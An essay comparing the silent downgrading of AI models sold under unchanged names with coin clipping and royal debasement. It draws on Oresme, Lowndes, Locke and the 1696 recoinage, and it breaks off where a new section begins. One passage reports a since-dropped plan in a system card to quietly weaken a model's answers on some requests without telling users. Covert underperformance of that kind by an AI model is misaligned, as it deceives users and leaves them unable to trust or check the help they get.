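# Silent downgrading of AI models under unchanged names, compared with coin clipping and debasement

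## What a model's name covers and what can change behind it

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model in its chat program ChatGPT, spent reasoning before it answered. The name in the menu stayed the same, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no price change. Subscribers who had picked the slow "Extended" setting, meant for questions that need depth and accuracy, got less reasoning than before until 4 February. That day OpenAI first mentioned the change in the notes, said the cut to the Extended setting was unintentional, and reversed it.

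A buyer chooses an AI model by name, pays by the month or by the amount of text, and sends requests to a data centre that the buyer cannot inspect. The seller can round off the model's numbers to save memory, substitute a smaller model or cut its reasoning short without changing the name or the price. Such a change is a silent downgrade if it makes the answers materially worse and nobody tells the buyer. The practice resembles two old abuses of coinage. Clippers cut metal from the edges of coins and spent the coins at full value. Rulers who debased a coinage put less silver or gold into coins of the same name. People kept accepting the coins by name because few could check the metal.

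### From the maker to the user

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It works on tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. The model calculates a probability for every token that might come next, based on the text so far. Separate software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds, and each one occupies expensive chips, so sellers usually charge by the token. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives the standard price of GPT-6 Sol, released in September 2026, as $2 per million tokens the customer sends and $10 per million the model writes.

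Customers can use a model through a chat app or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a named model and get text back. In a chat app, the seller decides most of what happens around the model. API customers write the standing instructions and choose many of the settings themselves. The same model name can therefore stand for different things in the two places. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes in spring 2026 made answers worse in the company's programming tool Claude Code and two related products but did not affect its API.

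Makers also differ in whether they publish a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, but only the maker and a few cloud companies under contract can run a closed one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company serves its closed Claude models through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three families of chips. OpenAI offers both kinds. Its *Models* catalogue lists dozens of closed models and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is small enough to run on a single H100 graphics chip.

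A request for an open model can pass through several companies. The maker trains the model and names it. A host runs the weights on its own machines and sells access under the maker's name. A gateway takes requests from customers and passes each one to one of several hosts. A software firm builds an app on top of the gateway, and the app's users may never learn which model is answering. OpenRouter, one such gateway, by default spreads requests for a model over the available hosts and favours the cheaper ones. The host DeepInfra offers the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 at two addresses, an ordinary one and a "turbo" one. If a customer specifies only the model's name, the gateway makes all of these choices.

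### The layers under the name

Everything besides the weights that shapes the answers makes up the serving configuration. A seller who wants to save money or time can work on the weights or on the configuration, and the main places to do it are these:

- The weights determine what the model can do at all. A smaller set needs fewer chips. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, costs a twentieth of what GPT-6 Sol costs per token, and although list prices are not costs, a gap that wide gives an idea of what a seller could save by answering some Sol requests with Luna. In ChatGPT the plain label "GPT-6" already covers both: since October 2026 the dearer plans get Sol and the free and cheapest plans get Luna, as OpenAI announced openly.
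- Precision is the number of bits that the computer uses for each of the model's numbers. Reducing it (quantisation) saves memory and makes the arithmetic less exact. Most models now run at 16 bits, which takes half the memory of 32, and some hosts go down to 8 or 4. OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by precision, and one of the values on its list is "unknown".
- A distilled replacement is a smaller model that its maker has trained to imitate a larger one. It is cheaper and faster to run, and because it copies the larger model's manner, a short conversation may not give it away. Some makers sell such models honestly under names of their own. OpenAI describes its voice model GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini as distilled.
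- The context limit sets how many tokens the model can take into account at once. Long contexts tie up memory and computing time, so a lower limit is cheaper, at the price of a model that loses the beginning of a long document. OpenAI raised the limit for ChatGPT's Thinking models from 196,000 to 256,000 tokens in February 2026, and a seller can lower a limit just as easily.
- Reasoning effort governs how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The intermediate steps consist of tokens too, so cutting them saves both time and money. Anthropic puts the trade-off plainly: in general, longer thinking gives better output.
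- The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's text. An instruction to be brief saves output tokens. It can also cost quality: Anthropic told the models in Claude Code to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and later measured a 3% drop on one of its tests.
- Routing decides which server, and sometimes which model, takes a request. It keeps machines evenly busy and lets a seller pass work to cheaper ones. A fallback is the case where the request goes to a different, usually weaker, model. From March 2026, for instance, paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini.
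- The sampling code draws the next token. It runs once for every token, so a small shortcut pays off thousands of times in a long answer. Anthropic used an approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens because it was faster, until a fault in August 2025 made it sometimes discard the likeliest one of all.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the software that runs the model, caching and the hardware to this list. It argues that the usual health checks miss all of these changes, because a service can be up and fast while its answers drift. The drift can break a customer's program or invalidate the safety tests the customer ran before launch. Some of these changes don't save the seller money. For example, one host in the study had moved to another hardware supplier after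 a machine failed.

### Dated versions and aliases

AI companies offer some model names that stay tied to one release and others that can switch to a new one. A dated version such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 refers to one fixed release until the company retires it. An alias such as claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the newest release of that model. In 2025 Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases usually move within a week of a new release, and advised customers to use dated versions in finished products. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model that paying ChatGPT users get. OpenAI changed the model behind it in August, October and November 2026, and each time recommended other models for products. Google says its "stable" models "usually don't change", and it gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind one of its "latest" names.

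A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed release or is an alias that can be moved to another release. Anthropic dropped the dates from its names beginning with the Claude 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed release, while claude-sonnet-4-5, which has the same form, is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* includes a passage for customers who mistake the new names for aliases. OpenAI tells customers that a "snapshot" locks in one version of a model, but the only snapshot listed in its *GPT-6 Astra* is the undated name gpt-6-astra. These names confuse some customers. After OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 on 10 December 2026, one customer asked on the company's forum, in a post titled *Clarification needed*, whether the plain name gpt-5-mini would keep working.

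A model's retirement is hard to miss on an API, because OpenAI emails the affected customers and the model stops accepting requests after the shutdown date. It is easier to overlook in the app. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, old conversations continued with a newer model.

Even the strictest name fixes only some of the layers. Anthropic guarantees that it will not update the weights or the configuration behind a model ID, but it does not say whether "configuration" includes numerical precision. It reserves the right to change what surrounds the model, including the router, the sampling logic and the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. If a fixed version starts to behave differently, Anthropic says such a change is the most likely cause. Its 2025 documentation made the broader claim that models with the same date were identical on all platforms. That may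 well have been true of the weights, but in August of that year a routing error sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers in its worst hour, while on Amazon's Bedrock the share never passed 0.18%.

A model's name covers even less in a chat app. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts the default thinking time of its reasoning models, based on experiments with speed and quality. Choosing GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT therefore did not guarantee a fixed amount of thinking.

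### When a change counts as a silent downgrade

Most buyers know nothing of the layers. They know the name and perhaps the test results that the maker published with it, and from these they form an expectation of what they will get. The properties that they are led to expect can be called the model's face value, after the value at which a coin passes when people count it instead of weighing it. A silent downgrade is a fall below face value under four conditions:

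- the model keeps its name;
- it gets materially worse in some property that buyers rely on;
- the cause lies on the seller's side, whether with the maker, a host or a gateway;
- no notice reaches the buyer.

The conditions for a silent downgrade do not include intent, because a customer's program can stop working whether or not anyone meant it to, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the provider was saving money or made a mistake. Intent does matter for blame. After the faults of August 2025, Anthropic responded to accusations that it had deliberately cut quality to save money by writing that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Even if that is true, its customers may still have had a silent downgrade. A few invented cases show where the conditions are strict and where they are flexible.

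Suppose an engineer installs a faster sampling routine that garbles one answer in two hundred, and nobody at the company notices for a month. This strains the condition about notice, because a company cannot announce a fault it doesn't know about. But the customers had no notice, so the month still counts as a silent downgrade, though an innocent one. Real bugs can also make it hard to say which better version a model should be compared with. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and reported three days later that it had fixed a fault that degraded their understanding of images. If the fault was there from the start, no customer had ever used a better version, and the models had fallen short only of their face value. This is why the definition uses face value as its baseline rather than last week's service.

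Next, suppose a host lowers the precision of a model and mentions it on page 140 of its new terms of service. Notice is again the weak point, this time because hardly any buyer will see what the host has published. Something close to this happened in June 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the document that sets out a new model's tests and safeguards, ran to 319 pages. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from it on requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on these requests, for instance by altering the prompt, without showing the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) contrasted the plan with Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, where a visible message tells users that a less powerful model has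 taken over. Anthropic dropped the plan after researchers protested.

Someone who read all 319 pages would have known that some answers were weak on purpose, but not which ones. I don't think the definition should count that as notice. Notice has to reach buyers in the ordinary course of buying or using the model and let them recognise the service it concerns.

By that standard, Anthropic downgraded Claude Code openly in March 2026, when it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and explained the change in a dialog inside the program. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it a month later. A downgrade announced late falls between open and silent. OpenAI gave notice about GPT-5.2 Thinking in its entry of 4 February, after 25 days without any.

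A cut in usage limits is a hard case for the condition about loss. If a subscriber's limit drops from 200 messages a day to 100, and each message is answered as well as before, the buyer gets less for the money. But the model has not become worse, so the cut falls outside the definition even if the seller doesn't disclose it. In September 2026 OpenAI reduced the allowance on a plan that still cost $200 a month. It emailed the affected subscribers and cancelled the reduction in October. A limit does become relevant if reaching it triggers a fallback. If message 101 goes to a weaker model while the screen still shows the old name, the buyer gets worse answers and has no way of knowing it.

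It is also hard to judge whether a model has lost quality when an update improves its code but flattens its prose. An average over both may well show progress, even though novelists are worse off. Because the definition concerns a property that buyers rely on, the update is a downgrade for novelists if good prose was part of the face value and the drop is more than trivial. Matters of taste are harder to classify. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant under the same name in February 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) relays the company's description of a more measured tone. Some users will have preferred the old tone. Their disappointment is real, but the change is not a downgrade unless OpenAI had advertised that tone.

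The last case is a user who was delighted with a model in March and finds it dull in June, although the service hasn't changed. The user has moved on to harder questions and stopped forgiving mistakes. This case fails on both cause and loss, but to the user it feels the same as a real downgrade. In a forum thread titled *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, one user noticed that similar tasks now took 10 to 15 minutes of thinking instead of 30, and could not say whether the model had become faster or was reasoning less. Sellers also have trouble telling the difference. In both August 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the first complaints about real faults from the usual variation in user feedback. A user who had kept the model's earlier answers could ask the same questions again and compare.

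## Clipped and debased coins, and how mints kept to a standard

A merchant who doubted a silver coin could make a similar comparison with a pair of scales, but few people took the trouble. Coins exist so that people don't have to weigh silver at every sale, and clippers and debasing rulers both profited from that convenience.

### Weight, fineness and the mint's profit

The amount of silver in a coin depends on its weight and on its fineness, the share of silver in the metal. English sterling silver was 92.5% fine, so a troy pound (12 ounces) contained 11.1 ounces of silver and 0.9 ounces of copper or another base metal. The philosopher John Locke explained in *Further Considerations Concerning Raising the Value of Money* (1695) that copper makes the coin harder, so less silver wears away in use.

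A coin passes by count when people accept it at face value, and by weight when the receiver weighs it and gives credit only for the metal. In *A Report Containing an Essay for the Amendment of the Silver Coins* (1695), William Lowndes traced the ways the English Exchequer, which collected the king's revenue, received coin back to the Norman kings. William the Conqueror had the sheriffs pay six pence extra on every pound they counted out. When the coin got worse, the Exchequer demanded twelve ounces by weight for each pound. Weighing could not reveal copper mixed into the silver, so under Henry II the officials also began to test the money by fire.

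Mints covered the cost of making coins by charging the people who brought in silver. The French scholar Nicholas Oresme, in *De Moneta* (about 1355), gave the example of a bar from which the mint strikes 62 shillings. The merchant who brought the bar gets 60 of them, and the other two pay for the work. If the work costs less than two shillings, the ruler keeps the difference as profit, called seigniorage. Oresme thought this profit fair as long as it stayed small. A ruler who wanted more could raise the charge openly, or put less silver into each coin and strike more coins from the same bar.

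A private person could take silver out of the coinage with a pair of shears. In the seventeenth century the London mint cut 62 shillings from a troy pound of sterling silver, so an ounce made 5 shillings and 2 pence in coin. (A shilling was 12 pence.) Suppose a clipper cuts a tenth of the silver from each of 100 full-weight shillings, which together weigh 19.35 ounces. The coins still buy 100 shillings' worth of goods as long as shopkeepers take them by count. The clippings weigh 1.94 ounces and are worth 10 shillings at the mint's rate, or about 12 shillings and 5 pence at the market price that Lowndes reported in 1695, 6 shillings and 5 pence an ounce.

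A shopkeeper who takes clipped shillings loses nothing if the next person also accepts them by count. The loss falls on whoever holds the coins when somebody insists on weighing them, such as a foreign merchant or a government calling in the old money. That person hands over 100 shillings and gets credit for 90, perhaps years after the clipper spent them. A coin can be clipped more than once, and seven cuts that each take a tenth of the remaining silver leave less than half of the original amount.

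### The Great Debasement

Henry VIII took much more than a tenth. From 1544 he paid for his wars with France and Scotland partly by debasing the coinage. The mint worked under indentures, contracts between the king and the master of the mint that fixed the alloy and the number of coins to a pound of metal. Lowndes read the indentures in the Exchequer a century and a half later and copied out their terms, noting the year of the reign for each. The amounts of silver in the last column are calculated from these terms, at 480 grains to the troy ounce.

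| Date of contract | Fineness of the silver coin | Shillings from a troy pound of metal | Pure silver in a shilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 1542 | 92.5% | 45 | 118 grains |
| 1542–43 | 83.3% | 48 | 100 grains |
| 1544–45 | 50% | 48 | 60 grains |
| 1545–46 | 33.3% | 48 | 40 grains |
| 1549 | 50% | 72 | 40 grains |
| 1551 | 25% | 72 | 20 grains |
| 1552 | 92.1% | 60 | 88 grains |

Within nine years the shilling lost five-sixths of its silver. Under the contracts of 1547, which kept the alloy at one-third silver, a troy pound of pure silver made 144 shillings, and the king took 84 of them. Economic historians still argue about why merchants went on bringing silver to the mint on such terms.

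Under the contract of 1549, the mint raised the fineness of its shillings from a third to a half, but it cut 72 of them from each pound of metal instead of 48. Each shilling therefore held the same 40 grains of silver as before. Anyone who heard only about the higher fineness would have wrongly concluded that the coin contained more silver.

The alloy was hard to see because mint workers finished the blanks by heating or boiling them, a process called blanching, which left a bright white surface. As the coins wore, the copper showed first on the tip of the king's nose, and Henry was nicknamed "Old Coppernose". The government had been secretive from the start. It had the contract for the 83.3% alloy in 1542–43 but stockpiled the coins and did not release them until 1544. It proclaimed the value at which coins had to pass but did not announce the recipe, which was kept in the contracts.

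Edward VI's government began to undo the debasement publicly in the summer of 1551. It proclaimed that the shilling would pass for ninepence, and a few weeks later for sixpence, so people who held shillings through both announcements lost half the coins' face value. Elizabeth I finished restoring the coinage in 1560 and 1561. Her proclamation fixed a rate for each kind of base coin, and a separate mint in the Tower of London took the coins in by count at those rates, gave the owners bills and later paid them in sterling. Lowndes relates that the queen told her people she had conquered a monster that had long devoured them.

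### Oresme on fraud and consent

Philip VI and John II had repeatedly debased France's coins two centuries earlier, and Oresme wrote his treatise against the practice. In his account, people once paid with pieces of metal that they had to weigh each time and whose purity they could not judge. They therefore began to stamp pieces of a fixed weight and metal with a design that everyone knew. The stamp certifies what the coin contains, so a ruler who keeps the stamp but lowers the weight makes it false. Oresme called this "a foul lie and a fraudulent cheat". He compared the ruler to a dealer who tampers with an officially marked measure for corn or wine, whom the law treated as a forger. He could see no motive for lowering the weight except to take in good coins and pay out light ones.

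He considered it fraud to change a coin's weight but keep its name. If the name, design and value change along with the weight, the result is a new coin, and nobody gains or loses, as when a mint makes two halfpennies in place of a penny.

Oresme thought a change of alloy was worse than a change of weight because it is harder to notice. As a remedy, he proposed that the community keep a sample of the proper alloy in a public place, just as towns kept standard measures. According to the introduction to the English edition of *De Moneta*, a French royal ordinance of December 1355 adopted the idea.

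Oresme found it harder to decide whether the public could agree to a debasement. He argued that money belongs to the people who have earned it, so the ruler cannot decide for them. But perhaps the community could decide to debase its coins, for example to pay for a war or to ransom a captured king. In setting out the case for this, Oresme wrote that a debasement raises a large sum quickly, needs hardly any collectors, and spares neither priests nor nobles, who escape most other taxes. People also feel it less than a tax of the same size. Elsewhere in the treatise he counts this last point as a danger, likening debasement to a chronic illness that does more harm because the patient doesn't notice it.

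In the end he allowed the community to do it only if the payment went abroad and was so large that the country would be short of silver for a long time. The coins would then have had to become lighter anyway, and the old standard had to return as soon as possible. He said that owning something does not give people the right to misuse it, and that a ruler once allowed to alter the coin would soon claim a right to do so. A community also could not give this power away permanently, and it could take back a grant it had made because it was afraid or deceived. A ruler in a real emergency should borrow from his subjects and repay them in full.

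One good objection to Oresme, made in the introduction, is that he took no account of wear. Coins lose silver as they pass from hand to hand, and English mint officials in the late fourteenth century put the loss at about 20% after nearly thirty years without a large new coinage. If a mint keeps striking full-weight coins in such a period, people will hoard them. A lower standard may then be an attempt to match the coins already in use rather than a product of greed, though that does not excuse lowering it in secret.

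### The clipped silver of the 1690s

By 1695 two kinds of silver coin were in use in England. Workers had hammered the older ones by hand, which left uneven edges, so a missing sliver did not stand out. Since 1663 the mint had made its coins by machine. The Exchequer weighed every bag of coin it received, and Lowndes, the secretary to the Treasury, used its records to find out how bad the older coins had become. From one teller's books he took the weights of 572 bags received between May and July 1695, each containing £100 by count. At full weight the coins would have weighed 221,418 ounces. They weighed 113,771 ounces, or 51% of that.

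Lowndes thought the money in ordinary trade was worse still, since the Exchequer mostly got the better of the clipped coins. He put the clipped silver at £4 million out of a total of £5.6 million but admitted that he was guessing. He was surer about the effects, reporting that buyers and sellers had to agree on what the money was worth before they could agree on a price. People quarrelled over bad coin every day in shops and markets. Sellers who expected clipped silver raised their prices, and people were so eager to avoid it that they accepted the gold guinea at 30 shillings, though it was first issued at 20.

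Almost everyone agreed that the mint had to melt down the clipped coins, but they disagreed about the new ones. Lowndes wanted to keep the weight and fineness of the silver but raise the coins' official value. The crown, a five-shilling piece, would count as 6 shillings and 3 pence. His main reason was the price of silver. The metal in a full-weight crown sold for 6 shillings and 2½ pence, so anyone who melted one made a profit of 14½ pence, and people would melt new crowns too if the mint issued them on the old terms. He also cited precedent. Under Edward I a troy pound of sterling silver had made 20 shillings and 3 pence, and now it made 62 shillings. The shilling had lost two-thirds of its silver over four centuries, mostly in open steps, and Lowndes could find no harm from this when there was good cause. He rejected debasing the metal itself as dangerous and dishonourable.

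Locke regarded clipping and lowering the standard as the same act, done privately in one case and by public authority in the other. By Lowndes's own arithmetic, five shillings in the new money would contain a fifth less silver, so someone who had lent 400 ounces under the name of £100 would get back 320 ounces under the same name. Locke asked how this was any fairer than a law that made creditors accept coins with a fifth of the silver clipped off. Lowering the standard was worse in one respect, because people could refuse a clipped coin but not a legal one.

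Lowndes replied that creditors were already getting coins with half their silver gone, so his lighter shilling would still give them far more metal than they were receiving. This is a fair description of 1695, but it uses the clipped coin to measure what creditors were owed. Locke held that the contract promised lawful coin, whatever was in circulation.

They also disagreed about the price of bullion in good coin. Locke said that silver cost 6 shillings and 5 pence an ounce only if the buyer paid in clipped shillings. At that price, a buyer using full-weight money would be giving an ounce and a quarter of silver for an ounce of silver, though a goldsmith could turn coin into bullion for less than a penny. The ban on exporting coin might push the price up to 5 shillings and 4 pence at most. Lowndes said that silver was expensive even in unclipped shillings, and he cited the disappearance of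 the heavy coins as evidence. But the heavy coins would have disappeared on Locke's account too, because people would keep them and spend clipped ones instead.

The historian Joyce Appleby accused Locke of treating a mint standard as a fact of nature. *The Science of Interest* disputes that reading, and Locke's text gives good reason to doubt it. He derived the value of silver from "common consent", and he defended the standard as a promise on which people had based their contracts.

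Isaac Newton, whom the government also consulted, largely agreed with Lowndes. *Recoinage Theories*, from the Oxford history project Newton and the Mint, describes his plan to make new coins a fifth lighter and to hold down prices through a control board while the war with France lasted. Newton seems to have accepted the loss to landlords and lenders as what property owners had to pay to protect trade. Parliament sided with Locke, and in January 1696 it ordered the mint to recoin the silver at the old Elizabethan standard. *The Great Recoinage*, from the same project, reports that London and five temporary provincial mints had produced £6.8 million by the end of 1699, more than Lowndes's guess for all the silver coin in the country.

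Silver still flowed out of England in large amounts after the recoinage had removed the clipped coins, so Lowndes seems to have been closer to the truth about the price of bullion. John Craig, a twentieth-century deputy master of the mint, called the recoinage a "social crime". The historian Stefan Eich defends it because a fixed standard gave people something stable to rely on when they feared the power of international markets. These judgements are compatible, since Craig's is about the harm the recoinage did and Eich's is about the promise of a fixed standard.

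### Who paid for the recoinage

Lowndes had urged that the public bear most or all of the loss. He argued that the holders of clipped coins were very numerous and would turn against a reform at their expense, and that votes in the last session of Parliament had given them great hopes of compensation. He estimated that recoining at the old standard would leave a shortfall of £2 million. The Britannia Coin Company, a coin dealer, puts the eventual cost to the government at £2.7 million and says a new tax on windows helped to cover it.

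In early 1696 the government still accepted clipped silver at full value in taxes and loans, with separate deadlines for different coins. *Sir Isaac Newton*, an unsigned account of the scientist's years at the mint, notes that this mainly helped the wealthy, who owed the most tax and had money to lend. Poorer people had to go through middlemen, some of whom bought clipped coins at a discount and turned them in for the full amount. The arrangement also encouraged more clipping, because people could clip a coin and still hand it in at full value until its deadline.

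Later the coins were valued only by weight. Old Currency Exchange's *Monetary Crisis (1690’s) & William III’s Great Re-coinage of 1696* (2015) quotes a proclamation of 10 June 1696 that required tax collectors to accept hammered silver at 5 shillings and 8 pence an ounce. At that rate, coins with a face value of £1 that had lost half their weight were worth about 11 shillings, 45% less than their face value.

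Debtors could lose as well. Someone who had borrowed £100 in clipped shillings in 1694 now had to repay £100 in full-weight ones. Locke had written that a heavier standard would wrong debtors just as a lighter one wronged creditors. He could reply that the lawful standard had never changed, but the borrower still had to repay twice as much silver as the loan had contained.

### What enforced the standard

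English law relied first on punishment. Edward I threatened anyone who clipped his new money with the loss of life, limbs and land, and by the 1690s clipping was treason. These penalties had little effect. Lowndes wrote that clipping had got much worse in recent years despite many convictions, because it was so profitable and so easy that even children could do it. Locke called it "so gainful, and so secret a Robbery, that penalties cannot restrain it". After the recoinage, Newton's main duty as warden of the mint was to bring clippers and counterfeiters to justice, according to the Royal Mint Museum's *Isaac Newton*. The counterfeiter William Chaloner was hanged at Tyburn in March 1699. Such laws could not be used against a king who debased the coin himself. Oresme had asked how a prince could be ashamed enough of a crime for which he put other people to death.

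The milled edge made tampering visible. Horses drove a mill that rolled the silver to an even thickness. A machine then punched out round blanks, and workers adjusted each one to the right weight. Another machine, which the mint kept secret, pressed letters into the edge of the larger coins and a pattern of fine lines into the edge of the smaller ones. The crown's edge bore the Latin for "an ornament and a safeguard". Clipping such a coin removed part of the marked edge, and anyone could see the gap without scales. According to Lowndes, nobody had ever clipped a milled coin. He also believed that hammered coins had been counterfeited more than a thousand times for each attempt to counterfeit a milled one, since the machines were expensive and difficult to hide. He may have been too optimistic about counterfeiting, because forgers did cast copies of milled coins, and by 1696 about a tenth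 of the money in England was false.

For its first thirty years, the milled edge protected the coins that had it but did not improve the currency in circulation. The old hammered money stayed legal, so people spent their worst coins and melters took the good ones. *Newton and the Mint* identifies this as Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Lowndes estimated that Charles II's silver coins, most of them milled, made up only about one part in two hundred of the payments at public offices. The milled edge ended clipping only after the recoinage had removed the coins that lacked it.

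A money changer could check a coin's weight by balancing it against an official coin weight. To test its fineness, an assayer melted a small sample of the metal with lead in a porous cup, which absorbed the lead and copper, and then weighed the bead of silver that was left. Weighing is quick but doesn't detect copper mixed into the silver. An assay does, but it is slow and expensive, destroys part of the coin, and was not something a shopkeeper could do at the counter.

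A test also has little effect if nothing depends on the result. The Exchequer weighed the 572 bags, recorded that half the silver was missing, and still accepted them as £100 each. Locke wanted light coins to pass only for their weight. That would have made clipping unprofitable at once and let the coins stay in use until the mint could recoin them, but the holders would have borne the whole loss. Lowndes proposed a cut-off that allowed for honest wear, so that nobody could refuse an old crown as clipped if it still weighed 18 pennyweight, about 93% of its full weight.

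In 1698 Parliament gave the public a rougher test by allowing anyone to cut a silver coin they suspected was clipped or false. The person who had offered the coin bore the loss if it proved bad, but the person who had cut it had to take it at full value if it proved good. Receivers thus had a reason to check doubtful coins and leave sound ones alone.

Unlike these measures, which all dealt with coins after they had left the mint, the Trial of the Pyx tested the mint's own work. Mint officers put a few coins from each batch into a locked chest, the pyx. From time to time a jury of goldsmiths, who did not answer to the master of the mint, opened the chest. They counted and weighed the coins, melted some, and compared the metal with a trial plate, a piece of silver or gold of known fineness kept by the Exchequer. If the coins fell short, the master was liable. Lowndes found a mention of a trial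 piece from around 1300 and dated the trial itself to a contract of 1344, though other accounts place the first one in the twelfth century. The trial still takes place every year at Goldsmiths' Hall in London, with a High Court judge presiding.

No mint can hit a standard exactly, so the contract allowed a small deviation, called the "remedy". Lowndes proposed two pennyweight in a troy pound of silver, or 0.8%, for errors in weight, fineness or both. For gold he proposed a sixth of a carat, or 0.7%. Goldsmiths exploited even small differences between coins. They picked out slightly overweight ones, melted them and took the silver back to the mint, which made it into more coins at the king's expense. Even if a batch met the standard on average, the public could be left with its lighter coins.

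Lowndes's survey of the contracts shows that England kept to sterling silver, or close to it, for most of four hundred years. The trial probably helped to keep the masters honest, though it is hard to say how much. But the jury checked the coins against the contract, and the king could change the contract, so the trial could catch a master who cheated the king but could not protect anyone from a debasement the king had ordered. In 1551 the contract itself called for a shilling that was three-quarters copper.

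For silver cups and spoons, England relied on hallmarks, which combined a label with a test. These objects carried no royal stamp, and buyers could not see their fineness any more than a coin's. A statute of 1300 set the sterling standard for them and forbade goldsmiths to part with a piece until the wardens of their craft had assayed it and struck it with a leopard's head. Sellers could not award this mark themselves, though it could be forged. From 1363 each master had to add a personal mark, and from 1478 the London goldsmiths, who tested the wares at their hall, also added a letter that changed every year. A buyer who knew the marks could tell who had made a spoon and which year's officials had passed it, so a bad piece could be traced to the people responsible.

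After the recoinage Parliament used this system to protect the coins. Silver plate and coin had the same fineness, so a silversmith could melt new shillings and make plate that passed the assay. From 1697 plate had to be 95.8% pure, so plate made from melted shillings, which were 92.5% pure, would fail.

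## Where the comparison with coins holds and where it fails

English law could punish a clipper but not a king, so it mattered who had lowered the standard of a coin. It also mattered whether the public knew, because people could adjust their prices if the king proclaimed a lighter shilling, but not if he secretly added copper. The ways an AI model can get worse under an unchanged name also differ in who caused the decline and whether the public knows about it.

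### Who lowers the quality, and who knows

| | Buyers don't know | The seller announces it |
|---|---|---|
| **The maker lowers the quality** | Secret debasement: a maker quietly cuts its own model's reasoning effort, as Henry VIII kept his new alloy in the mint's contracts | Open debasement: a maker announces that a cheaper version now answers under the old name, like Lowndes's plan for a lighter shilling |
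| **A host or reseller lowers it** | Clipping: a host rounds the weights to 4 bits and lists the model under its plain name | A light coin offered by weight: a host states the precision at which it runs the model |

A man who clips his own shilling wrongs nobody unless he spends it at full value. Similarly, a host does no harm by rounding off an open model's weights on its own machines, but it cheats its customers if it sells the result under the model's unchanged name. They pay for the model that the maker tested and get a different one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a host might do this because large models are expensive to serve and customers want the first words of an answer quickly.

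The host also harms the model's maker. In *Further Considerations Concerning Raising the Value of Money*, Locke called the stamp on a coin a "publick voucher" for the silver in it, and he thought clipping was treason rather than just robbery because it injured public faith. A host that sells degraded answers as DeepSeek R1 is using DeepSeek's name the way a clipper used the stamp, and disappointed customers may well blame DeepSeek.

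A maker that silently downgrades its own model uses only its own name, and it could argue that the name is its property and stands for whatever it chooses to serve. Oresme denied princes this defence on the grounds that coins belong to the people who have earned them. That argument doesn't help users of a closed model, who never own it. But his point about the stamp still applies, because a maker that publishes test results under a name and then sells under that name has told buyers what they will get. Customers who choose an alias agreed to receive the newest release, so they have a weaker complaint if it is worse at their task. They can still object to being served a lower-precision copy of that release, because they didn't agree to that.

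The grid leaves out intent, as does the definition of a silent downgrade. Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy for AI users, points out in *The Principal-Agents Problems 2* that Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same name before, during and after the faults of August 2025. Users who noticed the decline couldn't tell from the name whether it came from a bug or from an effort to save money.

Open debasement is the hardest case to judge. Locke objected to Lowndes's lighter shilling because it changed the value of existing contracts and because nobody could refuse it. Neither objection applies to a customer who pays by the month, hears of the change beforehand and can switch to a competitor. The maker does nothing wrong merely by selling something worse than it sold last year.

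The offer is less fair to a customer who has paid for a year in advance and who, like Locke's creditor, is owed 400 ounces but will receive 320. Leaving can also be expensive. A firm that has built and tested its software around one model has to repeat the tests with another, and a maker that knows this can worsen the model until the firm's loss roughly equals the cost of switching. Old test results and reviews also stay in circulation, and the people who read them don't see the announcement that the name now refers to something else. Open debasement is therefore acceptable if the maker gives early notice and honours prepaid contracts, and if customers can really leave. Even then a new name would be better, because buyers who never see the announcement would still see the name.

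A host that states the precision of the model it runs does not deceive its users. Some such labels are already in common use. For example, one compressed version of Meta's Llama 3 that people download to run on their own computers is named "llama3:8b-instruct-q2_K", where "q2" marks the coarse rounding. The English government also marked its debased coins in 1560. According to Li's *After the debasement (1544-51)* (2025), country people could not tell the half-silver coins from the quarter-silver ones, so officers went out to the counties and stamped a portcullis on the better kind and a greyhound on the worse.

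These two marks were enough because all coins with the same mark had nearly the same value. A precision label is less informative. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same open models at competing hosts and found that two services with the same label could differ sharply in accuracy. An honest label therefore rules out one kind of deception, but the buyer still can't judge from it how good the answers will be.

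A change can also be secret from some people and not from others. A software firm may knowingly choose a host that runs a model at 4-bit precision and build an app on it. The host has been open with the firm, but the app's users know only the model's name. If the firm advertises that name without stating the precision, the firm rather than the host corresponds to the coin clipper.

### What a coin has that a model lacks

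The grid is based on the assumption that models are enough like coins for the words "clipping" and "debasement" to apply. Some differences between models and coins weaken the comparison only a little, but others change the conclusions we can draw from it.

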